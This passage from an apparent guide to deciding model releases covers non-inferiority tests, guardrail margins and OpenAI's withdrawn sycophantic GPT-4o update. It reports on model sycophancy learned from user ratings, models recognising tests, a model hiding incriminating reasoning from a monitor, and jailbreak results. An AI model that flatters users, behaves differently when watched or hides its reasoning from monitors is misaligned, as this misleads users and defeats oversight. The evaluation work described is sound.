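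Researchers can estimate how often a model recognises a test by counting how often it mentions one in its written reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's safety report on that model, argues that this method misses unwritten reasoning and that the report underestimates how often the model recognises tests. It also notes that the evaluators were largely models from the same family, so they may share the model's assumptions. The critique does not claim that the model is unsafe. If the critique's argument is right, a low count is not enough to show that a comparison is fair.

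The developer can reduce test recognition by having both models answer messages from real conversations, where users allow this. For harms too rare to appear in those conversations, the developer can write two versions of each test, one that is obviously a test and one that resembles real use. If the candidate's lead is smaller in the realistic version, test recognition may explain part of its lead in the obvious one.

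### Turning a finding into a new metric

Sheshadri and colleagues found an unplanned fault in their own models and traced it to its cause. They had a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts and flag unusual behaviour that they had not planted. Most of this behaviour almost disappeared when they sampled new answers, but some models still went on to write the user's reply after answering. A judge built to detect this fault found it in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO.

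The cause was a mistake in the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message marked as a good answer. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the worst model's share of affected answers fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. The same labelling mistake among the chosen answers in DPO could plausibly cause the same behaviour.

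They measured this on 20 prompts, half of which came from conversations that had already triggered the fault. That was a sensible way to check the repair, but the 66.3% probably overstates how often users would have seen the fault, because prompts that led to its discovery are likely to show an unusually large effect. To add the fault as a row in the vector, the developer needs new prompts from ordinary use.

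The new row also needs a definition narrow enough to grade responses against. Pope and colleagues warn that their confirmed descriptions often combine several differences, some of which may be false. If a description reads "more flattering, less accurate and shorter", the developer should test each part separately and add rows only for the harmful parts that the tests confirm. The developer then specifies each new row like any other metric and runs both models on the new prompts.

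If the candidate fails the new row and the developer retrains it, the developer has to run the whole vector and the search again on the retrained model, because removing one fault can introduce another, as may have happened with Claude Opus 4.8. The retraining data must not include the row's test prompts.

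## Deciding whether the candidate passes

Each row of the evaluation vector is an estimate from a limited sample, and the developer must use these estimates to decide whether to release the candidate or keep the incumbent. The example below shows four rows for an invented candidate. Its preference result comes from 1,000 comparisons without ties, each with a different prompt and rater. Sycophancy is the share of matched prompt pairs in which the model's verdict follows the user's opinion. A negative change means the candidate did worse.

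| Metric | Sample | Incumbent | Candidate | Change (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out preference | 1,000 comparisons | 50% | 56% | +6.0 | must exceed 50% |
| Capability | 2,000 tasks | 80.0% | 79.6% | −0.4 | 2 |
| Harmful compliance | 1,000 prompts | 4.0% | 4.5% | −0.5 | 1 |
| Sycophancy | 800 pairs | 12% | 19% | −7.0 | 3 |

The sycophancy result is clearly bad. Harmful compliance is harder to judge. The measured loss of half a point is within the margin, but a different set of 1,000 prompts might have shown a loss of a point and a half, or none.

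### Three rules for one metric

Write D̂ for the measured change, SE for its standard error and d for the margin. A developer could pass a guardrail metric under any of these rules:

- **Point estimate:** the measured loss is within the margin, D̂ ≥ −d.
- **No significant harm:** the data do not prove a loss beyond the margin, D̂ + 1.645·SE ≥ −d.
- **Lower bound:** the data rule out a loss beyond the margin, D̂ − 1.645·SE ≥ −d.

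The number 1.645 gives one-sided 95% bounds. A lower bound calculated this way is higher than the true change in only 5% of samples.

The last two formulas differ only in a sign, but noise affects them in opposite ways. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a candidate that is truly 20 points worse, with a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The table shows how often such a candidate would pass, and adds a more precise test and a noisier one.

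| Standard error | Point estimate | No significant harm | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.1% | 8.8% | under 0.001% |
| 10 points | 6.7% | 55.8% | 0.08% |
| 20 points | 22.7% | 81.5% | 0.8% |

Under the no-significant-harm rule, a bad candidate is more likely to pass when the test is smaller, so a developer could get almost anything released by testing it on very few prompts. The point-estimate rule doesn't set a fixed limit on how often bad candidates pass either, and one whose true loss is just past the margin passes nearly half the time. Under the lower-bound rule, noise counts against the candidate, so one with an unacceptable loss passes at most 5% of the time, whatever the size of the test.

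Statisticians call the lower-bound rule a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that the test assumes the candidate is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation with up to 32 slices, which are parts of an evaluation such as languages or customer groups. Each slice had its own margin, so slices play the same role as guardrail metrics, and each had 512 examples. The harmful candidate lost 2.2 points on one slice, where the margin was 2, and gained 8 points on each of the others. The table gives the share of 20,000 trials in which this candidate passed.

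| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No significant harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Lower bound | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-significant-harm rule got worse with more slices because it included the usual correction for multiple tests, which requires stronger evidence of harm on each slice. The 99.7% release rate is an extreme case because the loss was only just past the margin and the rule tested for losses beyond the margin. Many developers use a stricter rule that tests for any loss at all, but with the same correction, it would still release this candidate about two-thirds of the time.

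Companies do report safety results in terms of significant harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the model "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to GPT-5.3 Instant on all categories of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. These are some of the scores behind that statement, as the percentage of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change (points) | Significant |
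|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 86.7 | 70.3 | −16.4 | Yes |
| Hate | 90.4 | 82.7 | −7.7 | No |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 94.3 | −5.7 | No |
| Sexual content | 85.7 | 80.6 | −5.1 | Yes |

The hate score fell further than the sexual content score, but only the fall in the sexual content score was significant, so the hate test must have been less precise. "Comparable" here means that the test could not prove a loss, and the true loss on hate may well be large. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI ran them without the extra safeguards it adds in ChatGPT, so ordinary users would see far fewer bad answers. The card does not state a rule for releasing models, so these tests may not have determined whether OpenAI released this one. OpenAI used much the same wording for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026.

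### Bounds for the four rows

Both models answer the same prompts, so the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. If each answer either passes or fails, the difference on a prompt is −1, 0 or 1, and only prompts where the two models' results differ affect the change. The standard error is:

SE = √((q − D²) / n)

Here q is the share of prompts where the results differ, D is the change as a fraction, and n is the number of prompts. In the capability test, the incumbent alone solved 104 of the 2,000 tasks and the candidate alone solved 96, so q is 10% and D is −0.004, or −0.4 points. The standard error is 0.71 points, so the lower bound is −0.4 − 1.645 × 0.71, or −1.6 points.

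If each model had attempted a different set of 2,000 tasks, the standard error would have been 1.27 points and the lower bound −2.5, outside the margin of 2. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 6,450 tasks per model. Pairing helps most when the models usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, as two versions of one model tend to do.

The other guardrails are harmful compliance, where q is 4%, and sycophancy, where q is 15%. Each preference comparison already involves both models, so the bound on the win rate comes from its ordinary standard error.

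| Metric | Change (points) | Lower bound | Upper bound | Lowest acceptable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out preference | +6.0 | +3.4 | +8.6 | above 0 | Passes |
| Capability | −0.4 | −1.6 | +0.8 | −2 | Passes |
| Harmful compliance | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 | Undecided |
| Sycophancy | −7.0 | −9.2 | −4.8 | −3 | Regression shown |

The lower bound for preference corresponds to a win rate of 53.4%. The sycophancy test shows an unacceptable loss, because even the upper bound is outside the margin. The harmful-compliance test is inconclusive. The candidate is not significantly worse on it, so it would pass under the no-significant-harm rule, but its true loss could be one and a half points. If the measured difference stayed the same, it would take about 4,330 prompts for the lower bound to reach −1.

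These bounds assume that the prompts are independent. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) shows how much that assumption can matter. Schröder trained a small language model to predict the output of computer programs and compared successive versions on 889 test programs. In one comparison, the new version was right on 93 programs that its predecessor got wrong, and wrong on 39 that its predecessor got right. If the programs were independent, a lead this large would occur by chance less than once in 600,000 tests. But all 889 came from 25 templates, and a 95% interval for the difference that allowed for this included zero.

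### Why more metrics need no correction

Statisticians usually lower the error rate of each test when they run several. A developer who requires every metric to pass does not need to do this, and Zhang and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Suppose the candidate is unacceptable, which means that its true loss exceeds the margin on at least one metric. Pick one such metric, for example harmful compliance.
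2. The candidate passes the harmful-compliance test at most 5% of the time, because that is how the lower bound works.
3. The developer releases the candidate only if it passes every test, including harmful compliance.
4. Adding other requirements cannot make release more likely, so the chance of releasing the candidate is at most 5%.

The argument holds for any number of metrics, however closely they are correlated. It also applies to the preference row, where the unacceptable result is a true win rate of 50% or less.

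A correction is necessary when passing any one of several tests is enough. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rules for releasing new features after A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the new or old version. A feature must significantly improve at least one success metric and pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail. In the paper's simulation, a feature with no effect showed an improvement on at least one of five independent success metrics 22.7% of the time. Dividing the error rate allowed for each success test by five reduced this to 5%. The guardrail tests kept their full error rate.

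The 5% limit applies to the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes, so more than 5% of released models can be unacceptable. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates, of which 80 are unacceptable. If 5% of the unacceptable candidates and 30% of the acceptable ones pass, the developer releases four unacceptable models and six acceptable ones. If larger samples let 80% of the acceptable candidates pass, the developer releases the same four unacceptable models and sixteen acceptable ones.

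More metrics do make it harder for a good candidate to pass. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing a candidate that is no worse, the chance that all ten pass it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In the simulation by Schultzberg and colleagues with five success metrics and five independent guardrails, a good feature passed only 25.5% of the time without any corrections and 85.9% with them. Their correction is to give each test a higher power, which is its chance of passing a good candidate:

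power of each test = 1 − β / (G + 1)

Here β is the accepted risk of rejecting a good candidate and G is the number of guardrails. For an overall power of 80% with three guardrails, each test needs 95% power. With ten guardrails, each test needs 98.2% power, which requires about 2.3 times as many examples as 80% power.

The harmful-compliance test in the worked example was too small. With 1,000 prompts, even a candidate with no true loss would have passed less than half the time. It would have needed about 4,330 prompts for 95% power.

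Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate that gained one point on every slice, with the same 2-point margin. The table shows how often it passed under the lower-bound rule.

| Examples per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing the 5% error rate by 32 was unnecessary, and it reduced the pass rate with 32 slices and 512 examples from 23.9% to zero. Correlation between slices helped a good candidate, which passed 95.7% of the time when all 32 slices shared the same random variation.

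### Why more candidates do need one

Choosing among several candidates using the same test data increases the chance of releasing a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly past the margin. When they released any candidate that passed at the 5% level, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing that level by 100, to 0.05%, reduced the figure to 3.0%. The simulated candidates had independent results. Saved versions from one training run are much more alike, so the uncorrected error would usually be smaller, but the size of the difference can't be known in advance.

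Correcting for multiple comparisons can change whether the candidate passes. Suppose the candidate in the worked example was the best of eight saved versions, all tested on the same data. Each version would then have to pass at an error rate of 0.05/8, or about 0.6%, so the 1.645 in the formula would become 2.5. The lower bound for capability would fall from −1.6 to −2.2, and the candidate would fail the capability requirement it had passed before the correction.

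The developer can avoid this drawback in two ways. The first is to choose one candidate using separate development data, then test only that one on the final prompts. The second is to fix an order in advance, test the candidates in that order at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. An unacceptable candidate can then be released only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The second method works well only if the best candidates come early in the order.

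Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured the effect of such selection on real data. If developers accept every update that improves the score on the validation data used to choose it, some will bring no improvement on new data. Across five collections of tasks, this was true of 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates. Most of the risk came from small gains. When the score rose by half a point or less, 38% to 64% of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most 4% when it rose by more than two points. The models made predictions from tables of data, including medical records, so the exact rates may not apply to language models.

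Sunaryono's alternative divides the data into three parts. It chooses an update using two parts, tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. It then accepts the update only if the lower bound on the gain exceeds a margin. With this procedure, at most 1.7% of accepted updates were false improvements. A developer whose human labels are few and expensive could use the same design to avoid setting aside a large share of them.

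The choice of test prompts can also favour the candidate. Schröder built the 889-program test from programs that the original model had failed to solve. On this test, the first round of training seemed to raise correct answers from 12 to between 92 and 131. On 2,340 new programs, chosen without regard to what the model could solve, accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%. A developer who builds a test from the incumbent's known failures should therefore expect almost any new model to do better on it.

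### The price of certainty

The bounds in the worked example rely on the bell curve, which is a reasonable approximation when the models' results differ on a few dozen prompts or more. Zhang and colleagues also give a sample size that is sufficient for any distribution of scores within a known range:

n ≥ W² / (2γ²) · (√log(1/α) + √log(K/β))²

W is the width of the range of possible differences, and γ is the slack, the distance between the candidate's true change and the lowest acceptable change. K is the number of metrics, α the error rate, and 1 − β the chance that a good candidate passes every test. With differences between −1 and 1, W is 2. For ten metrics, a slack of 0.02, a 5% error rate and 80% power, the formula gives:

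5,000 × (1.73 + 1.98)² ≈ 69,000 examples per metric

If the models' results differ on 10% of prompts, the bell-curve calculation requires only about 3,400 prompts per metric. The general formula requires many more, mainly because it allows for models whose results differ on every prompt. A developer who knows that two versions nearly always agree can use a paired test, which needs fewer prompts when disagreements are rare.

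Halving the slack quadruples the required sample, so slack affects sample size more than anything else in the formula. Under a 2-point margin, a candidate that is truly one point worse has one point of slack, so testing it takes four times as many examples as testing a candidate that is no worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested their general bound on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. The candidates blended an incumbent's weights with those of a version trained for longer. Each digit was a slice with a 3-point margin but only 35 to 37 test examples. All ten candidates in two series of tests failed, so the procedure kept the incumbent every time. In the second series, the candidates were slightly more accurate than the incumbent on average.

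No candidate could have passed with 36 examples. With so few, the lower bound is 41 points below the measured change, so a candidate would have had to improve by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time. The tests confirm that the procedure keeps the incumbent when data are scarce, but they do not show that it can certify a useful upgrade to a language model at an affordable cost.

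### Setting the margins

The size of a margin should depend on what the loss would mean in use. If a service receives a million requests a day and 1% of them are harmful, a 1-point margin on harmful compliance permits up to 100 more harmful answers a day. Severe harms need a smaller margin than mild ones. Rare harms also need a smaller margin than common ones, because a 1-point margin would allow a rise from 0.1% to 1.1%.

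With a margin of zero, a candidate identical to the incumbent would pass only 5% of the time, because the developer would be requiring a proven improvement on that metric. This may be right for a safety problem that the new training should have fixed, but requiring it on every metric would stop nearly all releases.

Larger samples cost more, which creates pressure to widen the margins instead. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to set margins by what they mean for the application, not by how uncertain the candidate's results are. If the harmful-compliance margin in the worked example were widened to 2 points after the test, the candidate would pass that row without being any safer. Developers need a larger sample when the one they have is too small for a sensible margin.

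Schultzberg and colleagues report that teams at Spotify also often struggle to choose margins, and that they hesitate to make a metric a guardrail when the test would need too many users. To guard against margins that are too wide, Spotify's full rule also rejects a feature if any metric is significantly worse than before, even when the loss is within its margin. Suppose a capability test with 20,000 tasks shows a change of −0.8 points, with bounds of −1.2 and −0.4. The loss is within the 2-point margin, but Spotify's rule would still reject the candidate because both bounds are below zero, which makes the loss significant.

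Spotify also runs this check on metrics that have no margin, such as the share of users whose app crashes. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant loss is not evidence that nothing went wrong. They accept this weaker standard because it requires no set-up and can still catch large losses. The watched metrics in a model's evaluation vector can be checked in the same way.

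The last part of Spotify's rule is that a feature cannot pass if the experiment itself was faulty, for example if the numbers of users in the two groups differ from the plan by more than chance would explain. The equivalent for a language model would be to check that both models answered every prompt with the same settings, and that the same version of the judge assessed all the answers.

### Small losses over many releases

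Each released model becomes the incumbent for the next comparison, so small permitted losses can add up. If harmful compliance starts at 4% and rises by one point in each of four releases, it doubles to 8% even though every candidate stayed within the margin. In medical software, this gradual decline is called bio-creep.

OpenAI's scores show how modest changes can add up over several releases. On the benchmark in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the share of acceptable answers in the category for sexual content involving minors fell from 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 90.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 84.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 81.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The last fall, of 3.5 points, was not significant, but the total fall was 11.4 points. The same cautions about difficult prompts and missing safeguards apply to these scores.

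Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed older model, or limiting the total loss over a series of releases, but they did not test either policy. For example, a developer could allow a loss of one point against the incumbent and two points against the model in use at the start of the year. The second comparison is another guardrail, so it needs no correction to the error rate, but it requires the developer to keep the old model and test it again alongside each candidate.

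The chance of error also grows with the number of tests. If a developer tests four unacceptable candidates in a year, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance of releasing at least one is up to 18.5% when the tests are independent. To limit the risk to 5% for the year, the developer can limit the chance of a wrong pass to 1.25% in each of the four tests.

### Weighted totals and vetoes

Under the rule so far, failing any one guardrail stops the release. The alternative is to give each metric a weight and add up the weighted changes. Schultzberg and colleagues note that a single overall measure avoids contradictory results. It also lets a developer rank candidates and accept sensible trade-offs. For example, a candidate that halves the number of wrong medical answers but raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by 2.1 points would fail a 2-point guardrail, although most users would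 be better off with it. The guardrail rule involves value judgements too, since a loss just inside the margin counts for nothing, while a loss just outside it rules out the candidate however large its other gains.

The main difficulty is agreeing on the weights. In the worked example, the candidate gained 6 points on preference and lost a total of 7.9 points on the three guardrails. The weighted total is negative if all four measures count equally, but it becomes positive, and the candidate passes, if preference counts 1.4 times as much as each guardrail. The test results can't settle which weight is right, and a team that wants to release the model will find it easy to argue for the higher one.

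A weighted total can also hide a safety failure, as a plain average does, even when the weights are meant to be cautious. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes software that decides whether an application built on a language model is ready for release. It has three published sets of weights, for users who care most about cost, risk or speed. Even the risk set gives policy compliance a weight of only 0.25, so a system that violated policy every time but was otherwise perfect would score 0.75 out of 1.

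For this reason, Maiorano combines the total with a veto that fails any system that violates policy, however high its score. When he removed key safety instructions from two systems that sort customer-support tickets, the share of answers that followed policy fell by more than 90 percentage points, and the veto stopped both systems. Developers would usually face much smaller faults, so this result is weak evidence of how the software handles small losses.

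Vetoes are better when the people who lose are not the people who gain. One user's enjoyment of the new model's style does not compensate a person harmed by instructions it gave to someone else. Weights are more suitable when the same users gain and lose, as when answers become more accurate but slower. Zhang and colleagues use both, with guardrails to decide which candidates are acceptable and a weighted total to choose among them. They point out that a candidate can be slightly worse on every measure, and so worse on average, without exceeding any margin, so a developer who wants an overall improvement has to test for one as well.

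### What to do after a failure

The candidate in the worked example cannot be released as it is, because it failed on sycophancy. Its result on harmful compliance was undecided. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release test for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The test can promote a candidate, block it, or, if the result is undecided, send it for review. In simulations where the candidate was no different from the existing system, the stricter version of the test promoted it only 51% to 76% of the time, so a developer should expect to review many harmless candidates.

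**More data** can resolve an undecided row. If the candidate's true loss on harmful compliance is half a point, a new test with 4,330 prompts would pass it about half the time, and an 80% chance of passing would take about 9,900 prompts. The developer should not keep adding prompts until the lower bound clears the margin, because this gives an unacceptable candidate repeated chances to pass. A second test at the full 5% raises the chance of wrongly passing such a candidate to up to 10%. A developer who expects to need two attempts can plan for 2.5% each, which requires a larger sample. In this example, more prompts would waste money because they cannot change the result on sycophancy.

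Retraining may repair a candidate that fails, for instance with new comparisons in which raters had reason to reject flattery. The retrained model has to pass every row again. Even with new prompts, each additional attempt gives an unacceptable model another chance to pass by luck. If a developer retrains ten times and every version is unacceptable, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is about 40%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the error rate among the planned attempts.

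**A narrower release** limits the model to uses where the failed metric matters less. For example, the developer might offer the candidate only as a coding assistant, where few people ask for advice about a quarrel. The developer would then need to test it again on coding prompts, because sycophancy may take another form there, such as approving a user's faulty design. The developer also can't choose a use just because the candidate did well on it in the old results, since one or two out of 20 possible uses may look acceptable by luck.

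A developer can also limit a release by adding safeguards. After GPT-5.5 Instant did worse on sexual content, OpenAI said that it applied an additional safeguard to stop graphic material from reaching users. The developer should then test the model and its safeguards together as the candidate. Results from tests and from experiments with users can be hard to reconcile. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in tests before release, while experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said that it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference. Serious failures of this kind are rare in ordinary use, so an experiment with users needs to be very large before the lack of an increase is reassuring.

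**Keeping the incumbent** is the only option that cannot make any metric worse, since the incumbent is the standard of comparison. But raters preferred the candidate in 56% of comparisons, and users go without whatever the raters liked about it. The drawback is greater if the incumbent has a dangerous fault that the candidate would fix. In that case the developer can set a wider margin for the less serious metrics, as long as they do so before the next test. The invented candidate fixes no such fault, so the developer should keep the incumbent and retrain.

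## A release that passed its checks and failed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It had done well in the company's pre-release tests, and the people who tried it had liked it.

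OpenAI is the only source for what those tests found, and its account gives no scores, sample sizes or pass marks. Its admissions are fairly credible, because a company gains little by revealing that it had no sycophancy test and overruled its own testers. Its explanation of the cause is less certain, and OpenAI calls it an early assessment.

### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

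An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and two points higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher. Training encourages flattery whenever the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight.

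Testing each change separately can also miss the combined harm, because small increases in harmful behaviour add up within one update, just as they do over several releases. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, and the model could have failed if one of the tests had measured sycophancy.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to overoptimise. He also quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the gold-reward experiment, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who rate answers with a thumbs-up do both, whereas InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. To test these explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without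 the thumbs signal and compare the two models. OpenAI does not mention doing this in its account.

### What the tests before release could show

The offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and could detect a loss of ability. The results generally looked good, including those from tests of behaviour, but OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

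The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly measured whether the model would help a malicious user do direct harm. They also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A user who wants reassurance about a bad decision isn't malicious and may never mention such subjects. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

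Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them said it felt slightly off. This was the only check that picked up a problem nobody had written a test for, but it could not show how large the problem was. OpenAI had not explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and they were more worried about tone and style.

OpenAI then had to weigh these doubts against the positive results. It released the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and has since called that the wrong decision.

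### The A/B test

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current model or the candidate. The two groups are therefore alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the models. OpenAI runs these tests on a small share of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

ChatGPT has so many users that testing even a small share of them gives a precise result. With 50,000 people in each group and about 60% of them satisfied, the 95% interval for the difference is only ±0.6 percentage points. But this precision applies only to what the test measures, and OpenAI judged the candidate partly by thumbs just after training it on thumbs data. Because the users were new, the test could show that the rise in approval carried over to other people, but not that their approval still reflected how well the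 model served them.

An overall result can also hide harm to a small group, such as users who ask for personal advice. Reporting that group's results separately may not reveal the harm, because people seeking advice may also approve of flattery, as they did in the experiments on quarrels. The developer would need a different measure, such as matched prompts in which users express opposite opinions.

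### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the developer gives a new model to a growing share of users and pauses at each stage to look for problems. This limits how many people a bad model can reach, whereas an A/B test estimates the difference between two models.

OpenAI began the GPT-4o rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

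A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people. If a fault takes three days of use to become obvious, a three-day pause at 5% of users cuts the exposure to a twentieth. The pause would also reduce the number of complaints, but a large service could still receive enough to notice the fault. If one user in 10,000 complains, 5% of 100 million users would produce 500 complaints.

Pausing a rollout only helps if someone looks for the right signs. The A/B test had already given the model to a small group, and nobody stopped the release. A developer who watched only user approval during the rollout would have seen the same good results. Reading a sample of conversations at each stage would have been more useful.

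The order in which users get access matters too. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and planned to add paying users and developers within days. Its strongest cybersecurity abilities remained restricted to a small group of trusted testers. This order reduces the risk of misuse, but it would be a poor way to find flattery, because security teams at work seldom ask a model for advice about personal conflicts.

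### Whether a sycophancy guardrail would have stopped the release

A guardrail would probably have stopped the update if the rise in sycophancy was as large as users' reactions suggest. The sycophancy test in the worked example uses 800 matched pairs and a 3-point margin, and a candidate passes only if its measured rise is less than about 0.75 points. A model with a true rise of 7 points would pass less than once in 100,000 tests.

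OpenAI has not said how much sycophancy increased. Users noticed within days, but there were so many of them that even a modest increase could have produced a lot of complaints. The test would also have needed to cover the right kind of sycophancy. One that checks whether the model abandons correct answers might not have detected that it encourages a user's anger. A test using short prompts with no user history would have missed any effect of memory, which OpenAI says made sycophancy worse in some cases.

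OpenAI would also have needed to treat a bad result as grounds for blocking the launch. If it had only monitored the metric, as it did with its hallucination tests, it would have weighed a bad score against the favourable A/B result, as it did with the testers' doubts.

Even without hindsight, OpenAI had good reasons to include a metric for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and Lambert notes that researchers had long known about the problem.

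The criticism that OpenAI should have trusted its testers relies more on hindsight. Lambert points out that odd models are common and that it is often hard to say what is wrong with them. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have vague doubts about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Then only about 23% of the updates they doubt would be bad. Blocking all the doubted updates would stop many good releases, but testing each one for a few more hours would cause little delay.

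Lambert also asks whether the new model might have been a better assistant for most purposes and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. If so, many users would have missed an improvement because of the guardrail. But OpenAI could not easily have kept the model out of personal conversations, because people use the same chat window for everything.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. It said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would describe known limitations when it announced an update, but it did not promise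 to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on how the company tested the model, gives some evidence of what followed. The tests include simulated conversations that measure emotional reliance, which in 2025 was still a research topic outside the deployment process. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests for deception, Sol was about ten times as likely as Astra to fail to tell the user that a search tool was unavailable.

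But the chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment mention no test of sycophancy, so they don't show whether the trait behind the 2025 failure has become more or less common since GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI now also requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it internally. It added this requirement after a security incident involving the company Hugging Face and after finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The requirement is consistent with the 2025 promise to let a model's behaviour block its launch, but it was a response to a different problem.

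### How developers report the results

The Astra card compares most results with the previous model's, but few of the tables include intervals, and the stated thresholds are mostly for dangerous capabilities.

| Metric | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval | Stated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% | Yes | None |
| Workplace tasks with a misaligned outcome, default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% | No | None |
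| Harmless biology requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% | No | None |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 60.5 | 64.7 | No | None |
| Predicting how well altered virus shells package DNA (correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 | No | 0.600 |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The two models' intervals are far apart, at 53.9–64.1% and 88.4–94.4%. However, the test favours a newer model, because OpenAI used attacking models to write prompts that would defeat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data for Astra.

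OpenAI uses the 0.600 threshold in the last row to help decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards against biological misuse. It is not a limit on how much worse a model may get. For image prompts, the card describes a decline on hateful content as "not statistically significant", much as the GPT-5.5 Instant card did with that model's lower hate score.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the card, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. For one piece of evidence, the company replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for that fall is about 30% to 69%.

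That interval depends on the monitor catching the same share of serious cases from both models. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitor reads along with its actions. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of serious cases with GPT-5.6 Sol but only 60% with Astra. The true numbers would then be about 81 and 57, a fall of 30% instead of 53%. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model mentioned this, the fall was slightly larger, at 57%, but that doesn't exclude tasks that a model treated as tests without writing so in its reasoning.

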